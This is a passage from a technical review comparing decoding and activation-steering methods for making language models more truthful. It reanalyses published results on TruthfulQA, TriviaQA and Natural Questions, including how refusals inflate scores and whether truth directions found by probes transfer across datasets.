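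|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 48.71 | 50.06 | 45.53 |
| TruthfulQA, declined | 37.33 | 41.74 | 45.17 |
| TriviaQA | 42.77 | 40.57 | 37.82 |
| Natural Questions | 25.91 | 23.84 | 21.36 |
| PopQA | 17.55 | 15.85 | 13.84 |

In these tests, DoLa lost about two points on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA when it contrasted the final layer with lower layers, and four to five points when it used upper layers instead. DoLa can therefore hurt performance on some models, so anyone using it on a new model should first compare it with normal decoding.

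For short factual answers, DoLa's lower layers look like a safer default than the upper ones suggested by its results on TruthfulQA. In Gema and colleagues' tests, the upper layers did worse than the lower ones on Qwen2 and slightly worse on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the choice made no difference elsewhere. This may affect other comparisons too, since *PruneCD* (2025), which proposes a rival contrastive method, uses the upper layers for DoLa in its TriviaQA analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

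### Refusals and the TruthfulQA column

The TruthfulQA changes on Llama 3 are much larger than those on the recall sets, and many of them come from how the judge treated refusals. Llama-3-70B-Instruct replied "I have no comment" to more than half of the questions. That reply is true but uninformative, so it shouldn't count towards the combined score.

It often did in Gema and colleagues' results. They also report the scores without refusals, and combining the two sets of percentages shows how many of the 817 questions got each kind of answer.

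| Llama-3-Instruct | Declined | Answered, true and informative | Rated false | Declined, yet rated true and informative | Published score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, normal | 359 | 275 | 158 | 89 | 44.6 |
| 8B, ITI | 208 | 484 | 102 | 56 | 66.1 |
| 70B, normal | 434 | 285 | 92 | 258 | 66.5 |
| 70B, ITI | 310 | 359 | 143 | 106 | 56.9 |
| 70B, CD | 427 | 286 | 96 | 338 | 76.4 |
| 70B, DoLa, upper layers | 447 | 272 | 90 | 115 | 47.4 |

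The published score adds the refusals that the judge rated informative to the real answers. For the 8B model under normal decoding, that is 275 + 89 = 364 out of 817, or 44.6%. Some of these refusals may have gone on to say something useful after "I have no comment", but it seems unlikely that 338 did with CD and only 115 with DoLa.

Excluding refusals changes the 70B results considerably. ITI, which appeared to lose 9.5 points, gave 74 more true and informative answers, but also 51 more false ones. CD, which appeared to gain 9.9 points, gave 286 true and informative answers, compared with 285 without it. DoLa's loss with the upper layers shrinks from 19 points to 1.6, or 13 answers.

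ITI still shows a gain on the 8B model under this check. The steered model answered 151 more questions, yet gave 56 fewer false answers. Fewer refusals account for part of its gain of 209 true and informative answers. If about 60% of the extra 151 answers were true and informative, which is the model's normal rate, they would account for 91 of the 209. This split is only rough because, as Gema and colleagues warn, each method answers a different set of questions.

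The rest of the gain is higher accuracy, but part of that may come from overlap between the labels and the test. Gema and colleagues tested on all of TruthfulQA with one stored shift, which can't leave out each test question in turn, so some of the tested questions must have helped to set the direction. The *TruthFlow* team kept its test questions separate, and ITI gained only 1.4 points on the same model. But in that test the model already gave informative answers 92% of the time before steering, compared with 64% in Gema and colleagues' test, so there were fewer refusals to turn into answers. The two teams also used different judges.

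Refusals explain even more of the Llama 2 results. With Llama-2-7B-chat, ITI raised the refusal rate from 12.7% to 21.6%, while DoLa lowered it to 7.2%. Assuming every refusal was counted as true, the share of attempted answers that were true was 57.5% under normal decoding, 57.3% with ITI and 58.1% with DoLa. Neither method made the 7B model noticeably more accurate, and the combined score changed because the refusal rate did. DoLa did better at 70B, raising the share of true answers from 55% to 63% by the same calculation.

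### Gains and losses without truth labels

ITI's losses on Llama 3 may occur because labels from TruthfulQA teach the model something that only helps against misconceptions. CD can test this explanation because it uses no truth labels. Gema and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the 8B model as the weaker predictor.

CD raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 49.57 to 57.77 and MC3 from 37.85 to 47.08. On the recall sets it lost 1.9 to 3.9 points, more than ITI lost on the same model. A version of DeCoRe that also uses the 8B model as its weaker predictor gained 5.8 points on MC1 and lost 0.9 to 1.5 points on the recall sets. So a method can gain on TruthfulQA and lose on recall without using truth labels. CD's gain is limited to multiple choice, though, because its higher score on written answers comes entirely from refusals.

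We should expect losses like these if the smaller model can already answer many of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 57% of TriviaQA questions right without help, so CD can penalise right answers, as in the Olympics example. The larger model is probably less certain about PopQA's obscure subjects, so more wrong tokens pass the plausibility threshold. That would explain why CD lost 9% of the model's right answers on PopQA but only 3% on TriviaQA.

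The settings for DeCoRe, which also uses no truth labels, support the same conclusion. Its best TruthfulQA multiple-choice result on the 8B model comes from masking 80 attention heads, and its published TriviaQA result comes from masking 10. Keeping the 80-head setting tuned on TruthfulQA would have lowered TriviaQA exact match by 4.4 points instead of 0.2.

### Why ITI helped one model and harmed the other

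**Tuning on each benchmark.** Chen and colleagues could weaken ITI on benchmarks where it did harm, while Gema and colleagues used one fixed edit for every benchmark. But Chen and colleagues also published a second table in which they chose every method's settings on TruthfulQA, and all 18 of ITI's scores are the same in both tables. Unless they copied the scores from the first table, ITI's gains of 2.1 and 1.7 points on Llama-2-7B-chat didn't depend on tuning labels from the recall sets. Tuning did matter for Activation Decoding, whose gain in the second table fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points on TriviaQA and from 1.2 to 0.3 on Natural Questions.

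**Steering strength.** This is the likeliest cause of the losses on Llama 3. If the downloaded edit only pointed in the wrong direction for trivia, it should have left unrelated abilities mostly alone. It damaged the 8B model on nearly everything Gema and colleagues tested, apart from TruthfulQA:

| Test | 8B, normal | 8B, ITI | 70B, normal | 70B, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions with a document supplied | 69.68 | 56.16 | 71.07 | 71.90 |
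| Linked questions with documents, reasoning step by step (MuSiQue) | 69.84 | 38.31 | 74.43 | 74.27 |
| Prompts with every instruction followed (IFEval) | 70.24 | 52.31 | 77.45 | 76.71 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries (XSum) | 47.61 | 34.35 | 61.32 | 61.33 |

In the first two tests, the text given to the model contains the answer, so a model that loses 14 and 32 points on them has trouble with more than recalling facts. The 70B model kept its scores on these tests and lost only 1.0 to 1.5 points on the recall sets. Recall losses were therefore large only where scores on the first two tests also fell sharply.

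The 8B model's losses are also consistent with a general disturbance. With ITI, it lost 14% of its right answers on TriviaQA, 24% on Natural Questions and 41% on PopQA. Right answers about obscure subjects probably have the smallest margins over the alternatives, so the same intervention would change more of them.

Storing the shift in the weights may have worsened ITI's results. A stored bias acts on every token, including those in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues designed ITI to shift only generated tokens. The prompts here are long, since Gema and colleagues put eight worked examples in each recall prompt and MuSiQue's documents are longer still. Measuring exact match with ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several strengths would test this directly.

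ITI's gains on these question sets come from the first two generations of Llama models, while the large losses come from Llama 3. Newer models may well organise their activations differently or have less to gain. But in 2026 Skifstad and colleagues found that ITI raised Llama 3 8B's combined TruthfulQA score from 46.2 to 53.2 and its MMLU accuracy from 64.7 to 67.2. ActAdd, another steering method, raised the TruthfulQA score further, to 59.1, but cut MMLU accuracy to 46.6. Whether steering improves or harms the same model's general knowledge can therefore depend on the method. MMLU is multiple choice, though, so these results don't prove that ITI would have avoided harming the model's written answers.

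**Refusals.** A change in how often the model declines to answer can explain much of the TruthfulQA column, but not the recall results, where Llama 2 scored higher and Llama 3 scored lower. If the change in caution had carried over, Llama 2 would have declined more trivia questions and scored lower, while Llama 3 would have attempted more and scored higher. The recall prompts that Gema and colleagues used also don't invite the model to decline.

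Many of the gains reported for ITI on recall questions come from tests where the model ranks given answers. *Steering When Necessary* applied vectors from TruthfulQA to Llama-2-7B-chat, and ITI raised MC2 from 49.54 to 56.50 on Natural Questions and from 61.22 to 66.49 on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues found gains less than half as large when the same model wrote its own answers. Ranking may therefore exaggerate ITI's benefit, but it can't explain the disagreement between the two 2024 papers, because both used written answers.

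### Baselines in papers about a third method

Both 2024 papers promoted a new method and compared it with baselines that included DoLa and ITI, a setup that can favor the new method. Activation Decoding's inventors, for example, reported gains of 0.9 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA across three models. When Gema and colleagues ran the inventors' code on Llama 3, the score fell by 1.7 points at 8B and 0.6 at 70B. The models differ, so this isn't a failed replication, but it is a reason to discount a lead of a point or two reported by a method's inventors.

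Gema and colleagues' test put ITI at a disadvantage. They report DeCoRe with the number of masked heads that suited each benchmark, but they used one unadjusted ITI edit for all of them. ITI's losses on Llama 3 apply to that downloadable edit and don't show how a better-tuned version would perform. Chen and colleagues' comparison was fairer because they tuned ITI in the same way as their own method. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ITI beat DoLa by 1.3 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions. On their two larger models, DoLa was ahead on every recall set, but ITI had almost no effect there.

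## What changes when only the labels change

Even a fair comparison of DoLa with ITI couldn't show what truth labels contribute, because the two methods also intervene in different places. Isolating the effect of the labels requires an experiment that intervenes in the same place and changes only how the direction, or the weaker predictor, is obtained. The most direct such experiment is an ablation by Li and colleagues, who replaced ITI's direction with others and kept the rest of the method.

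### Four directions in one model

The team steered LLaMA-7B in four directions and tuned the strength separately for each. KL divergence in the table measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, where zero means no change.

| Direction | Best strength | True × informative (%) | MC1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 25.7 | 0 |
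| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Weights of the labelled classifier | 15 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference of labelled means | 20 | 42.3 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without using labels for which answers are true. Classifier weights, which are learned from such labels, beat CCS by only 1.4 points, or about 11 questions out of 817. The difference of means, computed from the same labels, beat CCS by 8.9 points. Most of that 8.9-point gap came from how the labels were used, since switching from classifier weights to the difference of means added 7.5 points.

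Labels helped a lot in only one of the two ways the team used them. CCS and the classifier are the better matched pair, because both fit a linear probe and, at their best strengths, disturbed the model's predictions equally. The difference of means allowed a much stronger shift before the score fell, which may account for most of its advantage.

The random direction is a weaker control than it looks. ITI scales each shift by how much a head's output varies along the chosen direction, and the output presumably varies little along most random directions. At the same nominal strength of 20, the random shift changed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as the difference-of-means shift did. A random shift with a KL divergence near 0.27 would have tested more fairly whether disturbance alone can raise the score.

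### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed CCS to read answers from a model's activations, not to steer it. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question:

1. It turns each question into a pair of statements. "Are cats mammals?" appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
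2. It records the activations for both. From each "yes" activation it subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations, and it does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the word.
3. It trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, using the following loss:

   loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could do this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

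Swapping the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives 0.05. The loss is therefore the same for a probe that detects truth and one that detects falsehood, so the sign has to be chosen another way. Burns and colleagues chose the sign that scored higher on the test set, which uses only one bit of information from the labels. They also describe how the sign could in principle be chosen without labels, using statements joined with "and".

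Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS classified 71.2% of examples correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained on labels reached 83.7%. Using labels to read answers from the activations therefore raised accuracy by 12.5 points over CCS. Most of the datasets test things like the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so these results are weak evidence about factual recall.

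CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt misled the model. Putting wrongly answered questions before each new one lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8% using its activations. The direction evidently represents something other than the model's upcoming answer.

It is less clear whether the probe has found truth, because any feature that always differs between the two members of a pair can give a low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording of the answer, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. If one answer in each TruthfulQA pair denies a myth and the other repeats it, a probe that detects denial does as well as one that detects truth. Labels don't fully solve this, since a difference of means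 would pick up the denial too.

CCS still relied on labels in the ITI ablation. Li and colleagues trained it on one true and one false answer to each TruthfulQA question, and making such pairs requires knowing which answers are true. They used labels again to fix the direction's sign, and presumably to choose the heads, which ITI ranks by the accuracy of labelled probes. During training, they withheld only which answer in each pair was true. If the answers were truly unlabelled, many pairs would contain two false ones, and CCS might score below 33.4.

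### The same labels put to other uses

ITI's gain levels off with few labels. At the head with the most accurate probe, the direction Li and colleagues computed from small samples also quickly became similar to the one from the full dataset as they added samples. They take this as a sign that unsupervised methods might find such directions too, since each head's output has only 128 dimensions to search.

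In the experiment with 5% of TruthfulQA, where examples in the prompt did better than ITI, the team also fine-tuned the model on the same labels, which retrains its parameters. The informative column is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Use of the same 5% | True (%) | Informative (%) | True × informative (%) | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 77 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
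| ITI | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples in the prompt and ITI | 53.5 | 96 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

All three uses of the labels produced nearly the same share of true answers, between 47% and 50%. The prompt had the highest combined score because the model kept giving informative answers. Adding ITI to the prompt made another 4% of answers true but made answers somewhat less informative, and MC1 was unchanged. On this evidence, the labels account for most of the rise in true answers, and steering is one way to use them.

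Another practical advantage of examples in a prompt is that they need only correct answers, which Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply. ITI also needs false ones. However, the examples make the prompt longer for every question. In the recall tests by Gema and colleagues, the unsteered models already had eight worked examples in the prompt, so their baseline may include much of the benefit of examples, which would leave ITI less to add.

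Classifier weights steer much worse than a difference of means from the same labels, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) reports a similar result for a different concept. The researchers looked for a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B that separates pleasant from unpleasant scenarios, then added it while the model continued 250 unfinished scenarios. They used a separate sentiment model to check whether the continuations had changed as intended. The labelled classifier separated the scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction barely changed the text.

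The difference of labelled means did best overall in those tests. Two methods that used no labels also had strong effects: clustering, and principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. A classifier can rely on any small signal that separates the two groups, including one that the later layers ignore. A large shift in the mean is more likely to be something the model uses. An unlabelled method can also find that shift when the concept accounts for most of the variation between examples.

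The choice of what to shift also matters outside TruthfulQA. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a single attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 71.56% with ITI and 73.70% with SADI, a method that adapts the shift to the input. Changing one of the head's 128 numbers gave 74.53%.

That last figure is the best result from a sweep over every fourth dimension, so it partly reflects chance. Still, steering four helpful dimensions together scored even higher, and adding two harmful ones lowered the score. A direction for the whole head mixes helpful and harmful dimensions. In an example where the right answer was "yes", steering the best single dimension made "yes" more probable and "no" less probable. Such a shift raises accuracy whenever a model answers "no" too often, even if it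 brings out no knowledge, so BoolQ gains may not carry over to questions that ask for a name.

### Teaching the weaker predictor to be wrong

Contrastive decoding can also use labels to create the weaker predictor. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Yue Zhang, 2023; not the Zhang behind TruthX) introduced Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD). The method first makes a copy of the model that tends to state falsehoods, typically by fine-tuning it on false statements, though a prompt can also do this. During generation, it penalises tokens that the copy favours. The false statements serve as truth labels, because someone has to know that they are false.

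Suppose the question is again which planet Herschel discovered in 1781. These numbers are invented:

| Token | Full model | Smaller model | Ratio | Copy trained on falsehoods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 7.00 |
| Neptune | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the predictions of the copy trained on false data corrects the answer, whereas subtracting the smaller model's leaves the wrong answer ranked first, because the smaller model gets the question right. Training on false data addresses the main weakness of label-free contrast, that nothing guarantees the weaker predictor will be wrong. But the copy must also be wrong about questions its training data didn't cover, and one trained to repeat myths might still name the right planet, so ICD has its own transfer problem.

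With ICD, Llama2-7B-Chat matched ChatGPT on TruthfulQA and Mistral-7B-Instruct matched GPT-4, according to Zhang. These appear to be multiple-choice results, so they don't show that the smaller models would write answers as truthful as those of the larger models.

The version published in 2025 also reports gains on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text, and no loss of general ability on other tasks. This is evidence of some benefit outside TruthfulQA and on generated text. But there seem to be no closed-book scores for ICD on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, so it's unclear whether labelled contrast avoids CD's losses there. According to Zhang, the gains hold across model sizes and families.

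*DHI* (2026) trains the weaker model without false statements, using factual text and a modified objective that makes it hallucinate. This is easier to set up, but it still uses information about truth because someone has to choose text known to be factual. To measure what the falsehoods contribute to ICD, one could fine-tune another copy of the model on the same number of true statements with the ordinary objective and subtract its predictions instead. If scores rose just as much, the gain would come from fine-tuning rather than the labels.

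### Steering with contrasting prompts

The remaining combination is steering without truth labels. *Representation Engineering* takes ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and presents each one to the model twice, once with the request "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the model's activations in the two cases gives a direction. Nobody has to mark facts as true or false, because the wording of the requests identifies which end of the direction is truthful.

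They used this difference in several ways to steer two Llama-2 chat models on TruthfulQA:

| MC1 | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Difference between the two requests alone | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed direction from Alpaca | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Direction recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Small trained add-on to the weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Simply asking the model to be truthful didn't raise the score, so the steering had an effect beyond that of the request. The recomputed direction was the most effective, but it needs over three times the normal computation because the model also has to process the input under both requests. The trained add-on avoids that extra computation but requires some training.

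On the 7B model, the fixed direction gained 3.1 points and the recomputed one gained 16.9. In other teams' tests with TruthfulQA labels, ITI gained 6.7 points and TruthX gained 19.6. Adapting the shift to each input made more difference than using labels did, but only this broad pattern is reliable because the unsteered scores differ between these papers.

All of these are multiple-choice scores, so they don't measure whether a model steered to be "truthful" declines to answer more questions when it writes its own answers.

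Outside TruthfulQA, the best evidence on such directions comes mostly from using them to score answers rather than to steer the model. The team computed truthfulness directions from a few examples of each of four other benchmarks, including school science questions, and used labels only to choose the layer and the sign. Picking the answer that scored highest along the direction beat ordinary prompting with the same examples. The directions therefore contained information about which answers were correct, but this doesn't show that adding them to a model's activations makes it more accurate.

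In the LITO paper, steering with representation engineering gained almost nothing on Natural Questions, while ITI, using labels from Natural Questions, gained slightly more. This is only weak evidence that labels help on a recall benchmark, because the two methods also steer different parts of the model.

### Steering towards confidence

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, use the model's own confidence instead of a truth direction. Their method, USteer, applies the output step to an intermediate layer and finds the token that this layer currently ranks first. It then measures how well the activation lines up with that token:

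g(z) = (w · z)² / |z|²

Here z is the rescaled activation and w is the output step's weight vector for the top token. If w is (1, 0) and z is (3, 4), then g is 9/25 = 0.36. Turning z to (4, 3) raises g to 0.64. For each token, at several late layers, USteer calculates the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase g fastest and moves the activation a distance α in that direction. It computes a new direction each time, without using truth labels.

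This is almost the reverse of DoLa, which lowers the score of a token that an earlier layer already favours.

Liu and colleagues compared USteer with DoLa, ITI and TruthX on two question sets about common sense (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and two about mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA). The table gives accuracy under normal decoding, then the change in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows the net gain in correct answers across all 3,023 questions.

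| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, normal** | 50.94 | 58.52 | 34.19 | 37.80 | – |
| DoLa | +0.25 | +2.18 | +2.20 | −6.30 | +21 |
| ITI | +3.52 | +0.87 | +1.37 | 0.00 | +63 |
| TruthX | +2.13 | +3.05 | +0.68 | −1.58 | +38 |
| USteer | +3.11 | +4.80 | +2.05 | +1.57 | +80 |
| **Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, normal** | 77.72 | 68.56 | 79.91 | 54.72 | – |
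| DoLa | +0.82 | −1.75 | −1.06 | 0.00 | −8 |
| ITI | 0.00 | −0.44 | +0.98 | +2.37 | +18 |
| TruthX | +0.90 | −1.31 | +0.15 | +0.40 | +11 |
| USteer | +1.48 | +2.18 | +1.06 | +0.40 | +38 |

USteer answered 17 more questions correctly than ITI on one model and 20 more on the other, so steering without truth labels did at least as well as labelled steering here. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed direction is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning. Their own results don't support this very well, since ITI lowered only one of eight scores, by a single question, and gained more than DoLa on both models. They don't name the labelled dataset used to find ITI's direction when they describe the baseline, so it's hard to say whether those gains count as transfer.

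USteer still needs labels to tune its strength. The team tuned it separately for each dataset, and for Qwen the best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They tuned on validation questions and also report results on the validation questions of CommonsenseQA and AQuA, so if these are the same questions, the scores on those two datasets are somewhat inflated. Replacing the confidence measure g with the ordinary probability of the top token cut Qwen's gain from 38 extra right answers to 13.

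USteer helps most when the model is least confident. It raised the Llama model's accuracy by 14.4 points on the 5% of questions with the lowest confidence, compared with 2.6 points over all questions. Liu and colleagues warn that it can reinforce errors the model is already confident about. Widely repeated myths are likely to cause such errors, so USteer could do worse on TruthfulQA than these results suggest. The paper's main tests don't include TruthfulQA, Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

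### The missing test on recall questions

Li and colleagues compared all four directions only on TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, they tested the difference of means but not CCS, the classifier weights or the random direction. The ablation therefore shows what a labelled direction adds only on the benchmark that supplied the labels. The difference of means' 8.9-point lead over CCS could come from a better estimate of truth, in which case some of it should carry over to TriviaQA. It could also come from patterns specific to TruthfulQA's answers, such as denying the premise. The CCS direction might then do just as well on trivia, or do less harm.

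The later comparisons don't fill this gap, because USteer differs from ITI in how it adapts to each token as well as in its use of labels. A direct test would steer the same model with each of the four directions from the ablation while it writes closed-book answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each direction would be tested at its TruthfulQA strength and at a strength tuned on the new questions, with the random direction scaled to disturb the model as much as the others do. Exact-match scores would then show whether the truth labels help with anything other than misconceptions.

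## Probing studies of whether datasets share a truth direction

A direction computed from TruthfulQA should help on TriviaQA only if true and false trivia answers also differ along it. Researchers can check this without steering a model. They train a probe on the model's activations to tell true from false answers in one labelled dataset, then test it on another. If the probe does well on the second dataset, the two datasets share at least part of a truth direction.

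Some papers report accuracy, where guessing gets 50% if half the answers are true. Others report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

AUROC is more informative than accuracy about steering because steering uses only the probe's direction, and AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's cut-off between true and false. Suppose a probe classifies an answer as true if its score is above zero. On dataset B, two true answers score 5 and 6, and two false ones score 3 and 4. The probe classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because both true answers score higher than both false ones.

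### From TruthfulQA to trivia answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. (This is not the Liu behind USteer.) They trained probes on the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-chat, first with labels from TruthfulQA alone and then with labels from 41 datasets, and scored them on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. GPT-4 wrote the false answers, for example "Curling" where the right answer was "Croquet".

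| Accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat (%) | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, TruthfulQA labels | 82.28 | 60.40 | 54.70 |
| Difference of means, TruthfulQA labels | 77.08 | 51.70 | 50.42 |
| Classifier weights, labels from 41 datasets | – | 63.90 | 71.36 |
| Difference of means, labels from 41 datasets | – | 58.52 | 71.88 |
| Classifier weights, labels from 49 datasets, including the tested one | – | 67.34 | 74.50 |
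| Asking the model whether the answer is right | – | 58.40 | 68.74 |

When trained on TruthfulQA labels, the classifier lost 22 points on Natural Questions and 28 on TriviaQA. The difference of means, the kind of direction ITI uses, was little better than guessing on either dataset. Asking the model directly worked better than both probes on TriviaQA.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the TruthfulQA direction holds no information about truth for some datasets. Their accuracy scores don't quite establish this, because their formula sets the cut-off at zero for every dataset. On CoPA, a test of cause and effect, the difference of means scored exactly 50.00%, as it would if every answer fell on the same side of the cut-off. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a misplaced cut-off.

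These scores don't entirely fit Chen and colleagues' finding that ITI slightly improved the same model's written answers on both question sets. If the direction were unrelated to trivia, we wouldn't expect it to help.

Labels from 41 datasets raised the classifier's accuracy by 17 points on TriviaQA but by only 3.5 points on Natural Questions. The variety of the labels mattered much more than their number, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the earlier finding that ITI soon stops improving as TruthfulQA labels are added, and suggests that extra labels should come from different datasets.

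The TriviaQA result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the 41 datasets include versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the answers rewritten as full sentences, so the probe had labels from both collections in a different format. Its 72% on TriviaQA is also only three points higher than the model scores when asked directly.

### Trivia sets transfer to one another

Two other teams trained probes on the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. Neither included TruthfulQA, but both found that probes trained on factual recall carry over better to other recall datasets than to other kinds of task.

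Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested probes on seven datasets and three models of up to eight billion parameters. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, which are all sets of short factual questions, also worked on the other two. Probes trained on biology or mathematics questions mostly worked only on questions from the same subject. The team then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, for each dataset in turn. On average, the probe classified 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones as right, which is 59% accuracy if right and wrong answers are equally common.

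The share of wrong answers accepted also varied widely, reaching 69% or more in the worst fifth of the tests. The cut-off evidently shifts between datasets, which makes it more plausible that a similar shift lowered the accuracies in the TruthfulQA test.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested two Mistral and two Llama 3 models on ten datasets. They read the activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes on these activations worked well within a single dataset. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.85 for TriviaQA and 0.86 for Natural Questions with a document supplied.

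Most probes also beat guessing on other datasets, but few beat a simple baseline that needs no probe. Orgad and colleagues used the lowest output score among the answer's tokens as this baseline, and it reached 0.75 on TriviaQA. The probes that beat it were mostly transferred between similar tasks, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents, and a set of questions about film roles.

Their scoring is also more lenient than a test of steering would be. If a probe ranked answers in reverse order on the new dataset, they flipped its score, so an AUROC of 0.2 counted as 0.8. This is reasonable for testing whether any signal carries over, but steering along a reversed direction would push the model towards false answers. They also picked the layer and token that worked best on each tested dataset, which requires labels from that dataset for tuning.

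Labels from another trivia set therefore look like a better starting point for TriviaQA than labels from TruthfulQA. LITO's transfer results also suggest this, although LITO had far more labels from TriviaQA.

### How far apart the directions are

Researchers also compare the directions themselves, usually by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found a cosine above 0.7 between their TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, but below 0.5 for most pairs, which they call near-orthogonal. That term seems too strong, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space they used typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

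*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from three datasets in five models: TruthfulQA, the biology part of MMLU, and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B all the cosines were between -0.10 and 0.10. Even the directions from the two science datasets were nearly at right angles in that model, so the contrast between myths and ordinary facts can't fully explain the low similarity.

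The cosine between two datasets' truth directions also measures how much of a steering shift along one would be useful on the other. At a cosine of 0.31, the shift moves activations by 31% of its length along the other dataset's direction and by 95% at right angles to it. (These are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so they don't sum to 100%.) Increasing the steering strength increases both movements.

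Ordinary cosines are a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares them with a version that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each dimension varies and how dimensions vary together. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

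Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of zero. If activations vary independently along the two dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1, the probes' weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.8, because both depend mostly on the first dimension. They would therefore score answers similarly, but steering along one would move activations at right angles to the other. The ordinary cosine still matters for predicting whether steering carries over, because steering adds the whole vector.

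### Shared or task-specific

Azizian et al. and Orgad et al. argue that models have several separate notions of truth. Liu et al. think a universal one may exist, as did Marks and Tegmark in an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). That paper used simpler material, such as the short statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

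In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a shared direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. If large models learn truth in this way, the direction would partly track how reliable a text is. Popular myths may be a difficult case, since they also appear in otherwise reliable text.

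The two sides used different training sets, kinds of answers and parts of the model, and each difference could explain some of the disagreement.

Training on more varied datasets helped Liu and colleagues, who had 41, but didn't solve the problem for Azizian and colleagues, who had six. Azizian and colleagues also tried weighted sums of the six directions and a more complex probe made of 16 small networks, but neither performed as well as a probe trained on the target dataset.

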